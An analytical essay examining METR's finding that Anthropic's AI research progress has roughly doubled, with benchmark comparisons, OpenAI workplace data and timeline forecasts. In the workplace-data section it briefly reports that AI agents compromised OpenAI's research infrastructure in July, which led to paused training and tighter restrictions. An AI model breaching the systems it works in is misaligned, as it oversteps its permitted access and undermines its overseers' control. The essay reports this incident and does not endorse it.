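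The size of the excess supports him. Growth of 29 points a year is about 14 points above the old trend, and the Mythos jump accounts for roughly 6 of those 14. That leaves about 8 points unexplained, although Anthropic may have rescaled its index between April and November.

A mixture of a one-time jump and faster growth is harder to exclude. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope also fits the data quite well. The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 matters considerably for a forecast, because a jump that came from building a larger model won't necessarily happen again next year.

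Including unreleased models can also bias the comparison, because none of the four on The Indian Express's list dates from the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased points on the chart share a date with a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Suppose Anthropic had also had an unreleased model in October 2025 that scored 1.65 points higher than its best public one. Calculated from simple endpoints, earlier growth would rise from about 15.3 points a year to 16.3, and later growth, starting from a higher level, would fall from 29 to about 27.4. The ratio between them would then be 1.7, the same as without any unreleased models.

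Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether such a model existed. But the example shows that the same rule for including models has to apply on both sides of the breakpoint, and that a gap equal to three weeks of recent progress is enough to eliminate the difference between the two published estimates.

### Whether the earlier period was unusually slow

The ratio would also be high if Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow. METR lists this possibility among its reasons for caution, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

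After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist tested this idea in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, by looking at each company's models separately on Epoch's public index. The frontier's pace doubled in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's did, as OpenAI introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's pace shows no such change that year, but it about doubled in late 2025, with roughly straight trends before and after. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether the later break needs a new explanation, since it may come from Anthropic making the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

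If that is right, the overall frontier's pace should not have doubled a second time, and so far it hasn't. On Epoch's public scale, the record rose by 20 points in the 413 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by another 24 in the 459 days between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The pace therefore increased from 17.7 to 19.1 points a year, a factor of 1.1. The recent pace is 1.3 times Epoch's fitted trend of 14.2 points a year for reasoning models. Both comparisons rest on very few models, and Fable 5.2's score may come from a slightly different version of the scale. Still, both ratios are much closer to METR's 1.4 for all developers than to its 1.9 for Anthropic.

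The timing weakens the catch-up explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation works only if the company took that long to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic has not published the data that would show whether it did.

METR accepts part of this account. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now, perhaps 80%. If that share refers to the increase in the rate of progress, and the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR calls the estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on the share.

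This attribution is in some tension with METR's fitted line, which has a single slope for the whole period since October 2025. If AI's contribution has grown over that period while the slope stayed constant, the contribution of everything else must have shrunk by about the same amount. This could have happened if, for instance, a one-time gain from reinforcement learning was running out just as AI assistance became useful. Otherwise, the growth rate must still be rising, and 1.9 is an average that understates the current pace. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

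We can't tell from the surveys which of these possibilities is right. In informal Slack polls, staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments will produce nothing useful.

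### Tasks that are easy to grade

The AECI consists of tasks whose answers can be checked, and companies can train on such tasks more easily than on open-ended work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks therefore overstate what models can do in real workplaces, where the work is messier.

Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates from internal data that agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An index made up of tasks like monitoring would therefore make agents look much more capable than one made up of tasks like writing that code.

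However, these are differences in level. The slope ratio is too high only if the gap between gradable and open-ended tasks widened faster after October 2025 than before it. This is a reasonable suspicion because reinforcement learning expanded in those years and Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, but there are no published data to test it for Anthropic's models. METR also reports evidence in the other direction, that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The caveat justifies restricting the claim to well-specified tasks, as METR does, but not assuming that the true ratio is lower.

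An alternative measure, perplexity, avoids graded tasks altogether. It captures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits of surprise per token)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

However, the result depends on how the model's software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model needs 4,000 bits to predict a passage. If the software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, the perplexity is about 8.4. With 1,000 longer tokens, the perplexity is 16, even though the model predicts the text equally well. Counting bits per character would remove this problem. Perplexity would probably still show slower growth than the AECI, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

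### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR's chart shows scores for individual models, so outsiders can still move the breakpoint, drop the unreleased models or fit a jump, as dprkay did. They can't rebuild the scores from the underlying test results, so they can't change the benchmarks or repeat the fits that gave 1.1 and 2.9. They also can't judge the 80% attribution. METR could not check everything either, because it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models.

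The unpublished evidence matters most for explaining the gap between METR's two estimates. The benchmark fit could be as low as 1.1 under some assumptions, but METR's overall judgement centers on 2 and goes down only to about 1.3. Some of this evidence presumably supports the higher figures. METR warns that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than they should.

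Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding a table of how the slope ratio changes with the model list and the difficulty assumption, because a competitor would learn very little from it.

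### The policy threshold

The exact ratio mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it stated that the model did not cross that threshold.

In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticized how Anthropic reached such conclusions. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The evidence relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

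In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly accelerating research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true value above 2 plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both versions put the acceleration below 2, but readers of the public one would hardly guess how close the estimate was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

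METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

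The benchmark data can't show whether the speed-up is above or below a factor of 2. The interval around the estimate of 1.9 extends well above and below both numbers, and adding three unreleased models moved the estimate by 0.2. Judging whether AI alone has doubled the pace is harder still, because that also requires estimating AI's share of the speed-up. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra growth, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.8.

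In the statement ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

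## Other tests and workplace data: whether the growth rates agree

A growth rate is more believable when other researchers find a similar one using different tasks, graders and models, because a faulty set of labels or a misdated model is unlikely to affect every estimate. Outside METR's task suite and the capability indexes, growth rates agree only loosely. Time horizons on other software, mathematics and science benchmarks double every two to six months, while one measure of self-driving doubles about every 20 months. OpenAI's records of real research tasks are consistent with doubling times from about 3 to 19 months, depending on how an analyst interprets four percentages.

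### What agreement can rule out

Suppose several measures track the same underlying growth. Each result then has three parts:

measured growth = true growth + shared error + separate error

If an analyst averages k measures, the typical error of the average is

√(shared error² + separate error² / k)

If all the measures share a typical error of 0.4 doublings a year and each has a separate typical error of 0.6, one measure is typically off by about 0.72 and the average of four by 0.50. Adding more measures never brings the typical error below 0.4. The spread between the results doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error shifts them all by the same amount.

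One source of shared error is overlapping data. The ECI includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks, so when the two agree, it is partly because they share data. Different benchmarks also test mostly the same models, and nearly all of them favor work that is easy to grade. Lee points out that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges: its tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and rarely punish mistakes.

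Using tasks that are easy to grade automatically distorts growth rates only if models' advantage on those tasks changes over time. If training on such tasks raised that advantage from twofold to fivefold over three years, it would have added 1.3 doublings to the benchmark trend, or 0.44 a year, and every benchmark of this kind would show the same excess.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal steps. If so, two benchmarks can agree on a growth rate without either measuring how fast capability itself is growing. Comparing their rates is still useful, because a forecast about software tasks needs only a reliable rate for software tasks.

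### Time horizons in other domains

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It uses existing results from nine benchmarks that have public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take humans. For multiple-choice tests, it adjusts the usual logistic curve to account for lucky guesses.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
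|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | calculated by a different method | about 20 months |

Computer use is the clearest case of a lower level with a similar growth rate. METR puts it about two years behind the other intellectual tasks. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which over two years means a doubling time of 4.3 months, so the figures are consistent. Clumsy tools are one possible cause of the low level. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the examined failures.

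Self-driving also differs in its growth rate, improving by about 0.6 doublings (1.5-fold) a year, while a four-month doubling time means three doublings (8-fold) a year. It is the only domain in the comparison whose data don't come from a benchmark. One product is weak evidence that real work generally improves more slowly, particularly because driving demands far higher reliability than most office work, but this result should worry anyone extrapolating from benchmarks.

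Even doubling times of two to six months span a wide range, from 4-fold to 64-fold growth a year. Some of that spread comes from how METR estimated the horizons.

Many leaderboards publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a model's horizon h and the slope β of its success curve. In those cases METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own tasks. If all the tasks on a benchmark took people the same time t, the effect of a wrong slope would be

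estimated log₂(h/t) = (true β / 0.6) × true log₂(h/t)

If the true slope were 0.9 instead of the assumed 0.6, each real doubling would count as 1.5 doublings, and a true doubling time of 4 months would appear as 2.7 months. A wide mix of task lengths reduces this distortion. METR saw this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with a slope well above 0.6. The approximate method gave faster growth there than a fit to the separate results for easy, medium and hard problems. METR had no task-level results for either computer-use benchmark, so the apparent agreement between these benchmarks and the other domains depends on the assumed slope.

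The estimates of how long tasks take humans also matter. To account for human failures, METR divided each estimated time by the share of people who would succeed. It used a 72% success rate for every OSWorld task, which raises all the horizons by a factor of 1.4 and leaves their growth rate unchanged. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, it assumed success rates that fell from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. This adjustment increased the ratio between the longest and shortest question times from METR's initial assumption of 5 to about 49.

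This adjustment stretches the scale from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. The mock AIME has one of the fastest growth rates in the comparison, doubling about every three months. If the adjustment stretched the scale evenly, the doubling time without it would be about seven months. Dividing by the success rate is defensible, since a question that nine people in ten fail is harder than its solution time alone would indicate. But METR's main time horizon series leaves out failed human attempts, so its growth rate and the mock AIME's are calculated differently.

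Missing models have a similar effect. The LiveCodeBench leaderboard starts with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and leaves out the larger Claude 3 Opus, which would probably have scored much better. This low starting point makes later growth look faster. The nine benchmarks also include SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty time labels produced the 70-day doubling time in METR's original paper.

On some tests, a time horizon has no clear meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, without correcting for guessing, the slope is only about 0.14. At that slope, raising a score from 50% to 60% would multiply the time horizon by more than seven, compared with 1.6 at a slope of 0.6. METR sensibly left a benchmark out of its main analysis if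 more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job hardly predicted whether o1 could do it, so a "price horizon" would be no better.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it warned that people may create benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve. That would bias the whole comparison towards fast growth, and adding more benchmarks wouldn't remove that bias.

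### Messier tasks

METR's original time horizon paper included a partial test of the easy-grading objection. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness, meaning features such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Witkin stresses that no model passed 30% of the messier half. Success rates were much lower on that half, but Kwa and colleagues found that they rose at a similar pace on both halves.

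The test addresses only part of the objection, because software also scored the messy tasks. METR reports that models do worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm grades it. This does not establish whether the gap is widening. In its cross-domain study, METR wrote that it did not know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in their growth rates.

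### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Records of what employees ask AI agents to do, and how often the agents succeed, could answer that question. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used such records to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate both AI's current ability and its growth. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for requests that were unclear or impossible.

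Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies about 9 hours and 6 hours. The extrapolations use a rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using 4 hours instead reduces the multiples to 15 and 27, although models have improved since then.

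METR's times are for people new to a project. In its comparison, the engineers who maintained a codebase were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. If the company records use an experienced employee's time, that difference could explain most of the remaining gap at OpenAI.

Unclear requests could explain more of it. If 15% of requests are impossible to satisfy, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. At a slope of 0.6, that makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter. A constant share of impossible requests would lower every month's horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

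The low level is compatible with fast growth, but Naam's more important claim is that growth is also slow. That claim relies only on OpenAI's data, because Google published figures for only one period.

OpenAI's first report, from September 2026, covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks from members of the research organization, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It also included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, so the workplace data, like benchmarks, overrepresent work whose success is easy to check, though less strongly.

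The November update revised the method and extended the data to October. OpenAI reports that between March and October, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These four numbers are enough for a rough time horizon. The middles of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart, so the slope β is the difference between the two log-odds:

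March: β = −1.21 − (−1.90) = 0.69

October: β = −0.16 − (−0.62) = 0.46

The first two rows below give the horizons we get by extending each line to 50% or 80% success. The next two rows use the average slope for both months, and the last row changes one of the March percentages.

| Success rate and slope | March (minutes) | October (minutes) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 | 133 | 5.0 |
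| 80%, separate slopes | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| 50%, shared slope | 37 | 150 | 3.5 |
| 80%, shared slope | 7 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 80%, separate slopes, with 16% instead of 13% for the longer tasks in March | 3 | 16 | 2.9 |

The same data can therefore support or contradict Naam's conclusion. Growth at 80% looks slow because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The flattening may be real, since an agent can become capable of harder work without becoming much more dependable. But changing one estimate by three percentage points shortens the doubling time from 19 months to less than three. On METR's tasks, Barry found that a shared slope predicted left-out results best, and using a shared slope here makes growth equally fast at both success rates.

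The 80% rows are extrapolations far below two hours, and including OpenAI's shorter tasks in the fit would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon. The October estimate of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's adjusted figure.

Naam's growth comparison runs only from June to October, which is long enough to rule out extremely fast growth but too short to establish a slow rate. If each of the five monthly horizons has an independent error of half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), the slope has a standard error of 1.9 doublings a year. METR's rate since 2023 is 2.8 doublings a year. If OpenAI's agents were improving at that rate, about one in 14 such five-month series would still show no growth.

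That calculation also assumes that researchers kept delegating the same kinds of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large because agents succeed on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of a mix of just these two kinds of task, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. That 11-point rise would equal almost half of the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks.

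There is some sign of such a shift, since monitoring was among the uses that grew notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate more complex work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. To separate changes in the tasks from improvement in the agents, OpenAI could hold the mix of tasks fixed or give a sample of old requests to new models.

Joining the September and November series would add another error. In the September data, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, but the November headline figures include only unaided successes. A series that used the September rates for early 2026 and the November rates for later months would start too high and understate growth.

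The June-to-October period was also unusual inside OpenAI. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused some training, and in August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. If those limits kept researchers from using the strongest agents as freely, measured success would have grown more slowly for reasons unrelated to ability.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch's index since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and their points are not the same size unless the indexes share the same anchors. At 16.4 points a year, time horizons would double every 3.7 months if each doubling took five points, or about every five months if it took 6.9,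 as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Both doubling times are close to the workplace estimates for 50% success and far below the 19 months for 80%.

Other workplace numbers grew much faster than any capability measure. The median researcher's daily spending on agents, at list prices, rose 62% between September and October, which would be a more than 300-fold increase if that rate continued for a year. Infobae reports that agents' working time per researcher was 11 times as high as in May. These figures measure how much people use agents, which can rise because of habit, easier access or more computing power as well as better models.

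### Tasks that need judgment

Measuring work that software can't score is the most direct way to test the easy-grading objection. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added such tasks to METR's evaluations of public models. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

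These results make it harder to apply METR's main time horizons to all research work, because choosing a good question is a large part of research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

They are much less informative about growth. A model's chance of producing a useful design could rise from 1% to 5%, which at a slope of 0.6 would be almost three doublings of its time horizon. At 5%, the model would still have more than a one-in-three chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. A test that every model fails therefore can't distinguish rapid improvement from none.

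Graded ratings would show progress sooner than a verdict of useful or not useful. The task of scoring arguments may suit graded ratings better, because a model's scores can get closer to human experts' scores before matching them. METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models and have people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Otherwise, the raters' standards could rise with the models' abilities and make growth look slower than it is.

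## Forecasts: how far a correction moves the predicted date

People follow growth rates largely to predict when AI will reach some level of ability. The predicted date depends on the current level, the target, the doubling time and the assumed shape of the trend. Cutting the best model's time horizon by 40% typically delays the date by about three months. Switching between METR's published doubling times can move it by more than a year, and redefining the target can move it further.

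### From a doubling time to a date

If growth continues at a constant rate, then

time to target = log₂(target / current level) × doubling time

Suppose the current time horizon is 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching the target takes 3.8 doublings. METR's January 2026 update gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon would reach the target in 2.0 years (February 2028), 1.4 years (June 2027) or 0.9 years (January 2027), respectively.

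| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Years at 196 days | Years at 131 days | Years at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 125 years of work | 14.3 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

A 40% cut to the current level adds log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74, doublings to the number needed to reach each target. At 131 days per doubling, this delays every target in the table by 97 days. The delay from an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings needed. If the true doubling time is 10% longer, the delay is 50 days for the one-month target, 97 days for the one-year target and 188 days for the 125-year target.

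Correcting the newest model's horizon usually changes the fitted growth rate too. Leaving out METR's public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% and lengthens the doubling time in the nine-model fit from 133 days to 138. Together, these changes delay the predicted date of a one-month horizon by about 120 days, 23 of which come from the slower growth rate. Forecasters can depend less on one model by starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model's horizon. That line gives a horizon of about 8 hours in February 2026, and from there the same correction delays the date by about six weeks.

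### Choosing among published rates

At the start of 2026, Cotra had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. The best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that allowing for a faster trend raised the median forecast only to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Growth from 5 to 24 hours in a year means a doubling time of 161 days. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast would have been about 34 hours, and with 89 days, about 86 hours. Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours within weeks of the start of the year.

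Others besides Cotra also forecast too little growth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" were also too low. This favors using the recent rates, but 18 months of fast growth can't show how well those rates will predict progress if growth changes.

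*METR Time Horizons*, the blog post that interprets METR's update as growth of 10 times a year, argues that at least one of three things must be true: models can master these benchmarks without reaching human-level general intelligence, the fast growth is temporary, or human-level AI will arrive in the late 2020s. It suggests that growth will most likely slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up too much computing power to keep scaling so quickly.

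In the post's slowdown scenario, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still leave time horizons about 10 times as long as under the old trend, or two years ahead of that trend. In the worked example, switching from 3.5-month to seven-month doublings at the end of 2026 moves the one-month target from 1.1 to 1.3 years away and the 125-year target from 4.2 to 7.5 years away.

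One commenter on the post thought the slowdown was already visible in 80% time horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. Barry's analysis suggests another explanation for at least the newest model in that comparison, Opus 4.6, because a few failures on easy tasks had greatly lowered its 80% horizon.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 131 days instead of 196. The stated reason is that the period since 2023 better matches when people have applied frontier AI to research. It also matches the paper's data on research staff growth, which start in late 2022.

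The paper asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. In its model, that requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough. The condition for taking over tasks is

k × s × g / ((1 − σ) × r) > 1

Here g is the growth rate of time horizons (ln 2 × 365 / doubling time), and s is the share of that growth due to better software, estimated at 0.46. The parameter k describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work. The parameter σ (0.61) measures how easily progress on one task can substitute for progress on another, and r (0.86) is the yearly growth rate of research staff.

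The ratio is about 3.5 with a doubling time of 131 days and 2.3 with one of 196 days. It falls to 1 only at about 450 days. The condition on running costs is much closer to failing, with a central ratio of 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations.

In the paper's sensitivity analysis, uncertainty about time horizon growth explains almost none of the variation in this outcome, while uncertainty about efficiency explains 45%. But the simulations draw doubling times mostly between 107 and 161 days, so the analysis hardly tests the choice between 131 and 196 days. Centering the doubling times on 196 days would lower the share of simulations that meet the task condition from 85% to roughly two-thirds, and the share that meet both conditions from 49% to roughly 40%. The choice of time window therefore matters more than the sensitivity analysis suggests, though still less than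 the uncertainty about efficiency.

### Three ways to anchor one forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to depend less on any one data series. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when AI will become an Automated Coder, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

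Their model simulates the growth of effective compute (training compute times efficiency). To get a date, they need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and they estimate it in three ways:

- **Time horizon:** they choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would have and extend METR's trend to it.
- **Revenue:** they choose the yearly revenue that the leading AI company would have at that point. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.
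- **Coding uplift:** they estimate how much AI currently speeds up software engineers and how fast that speed-up is growing.

They give coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what value corresponds to an Automated Coder. A simplified version of this method takes one line of arithmetic. If AI makes engineers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1, and the gain is assumed to double at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months:

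log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, bottom of that range | April 2030 |
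| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

An uplift of 1.2 is a 20% gain, five times the 4% gain from an uplift of 1.04. That difference alone delays the predicted date by almost a year. METR thought its estimates were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Survey estimates are probably too high.

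The three methods gave similar dates when run through the full model. The AI Futures Project treats this as mildly encouraging evidence of robustness, and it made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement does provide some evidence, because a flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't affect a company's revenue, and exaggerated survey answers wouldn't affect time horizons. The forecasters also tried not to look at the resulting dates when choosing their inputs, although Lifland had already seen results from the simplified uplift model.

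However, the methods have much in common. They all rely on the same simulation of effective compute, so if compute growth slows more than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early and will still agree. Halstead notes that the forecasters had not updated the model's input series since December 2025. The revenue method and one correction to the growth rate of coding uplift both use the ECI. The same three people also chose the inputs for every method, including the revenue or time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

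The forecasters' final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, a much wider spread than the three methods produced. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070. Part of the spread comes from adjustments for possible errors in the model, and past revisions suggest such adjustments are sensible. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that an earlier redesign delayed the forecast date for full coding automation by three to five years, largely because the new model assumed less help from AI before that point. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

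### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the world's best human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

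They call METR's report the biggest single source of the change. From METR's overall estimate and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, they calculate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Their methods now give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
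| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

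The last row isolates the effect of the new estimate, because the model and its other inputs are unchanged. The 1.7 estimate alone brought the median forward to February 2027, earlier than any other method in the table. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the date later, because it implies slower growth than most of the remaining simulations have.

This method selects simulations that were very unlikely under the model and assumes that they describe the future well. A result that had a 4% chance under the model can also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible errors but reached no strong conclusions.

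Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In November 2026, the middle of 2030 was 3.6 years away. A constant speed-up of 1.7 times would shorten that to 2.1 years, which gives late 2028. The rest of the shift, at least half of it, depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, or on AI already being closer to the target than Lifland had thought.

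The 1.7 figure is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. If this happened at Anthropic, everything else would account for a factor of about 1.6 in a twofold overall speed-up.

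Tadepalli also cites a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of staff or 30% of the team's computing power to keep current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, this implies AI has sped up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. That probably understates the effect, because the question leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already provided, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's.

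### Changing the target

The choice of milestone can shift the predicted date more than any of these corrections. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for an Automated Coder but about the end of 2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that a later milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about the step from automated AI research to this milestone, and that this step might require slow data collection in other fields.

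"A time horizon of one month" can mean several things, depending partly on the reliability required. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only 70 minutes, so requiring 80% reliability adds 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that moves the one-month target from 1.4 years away to 2.6.

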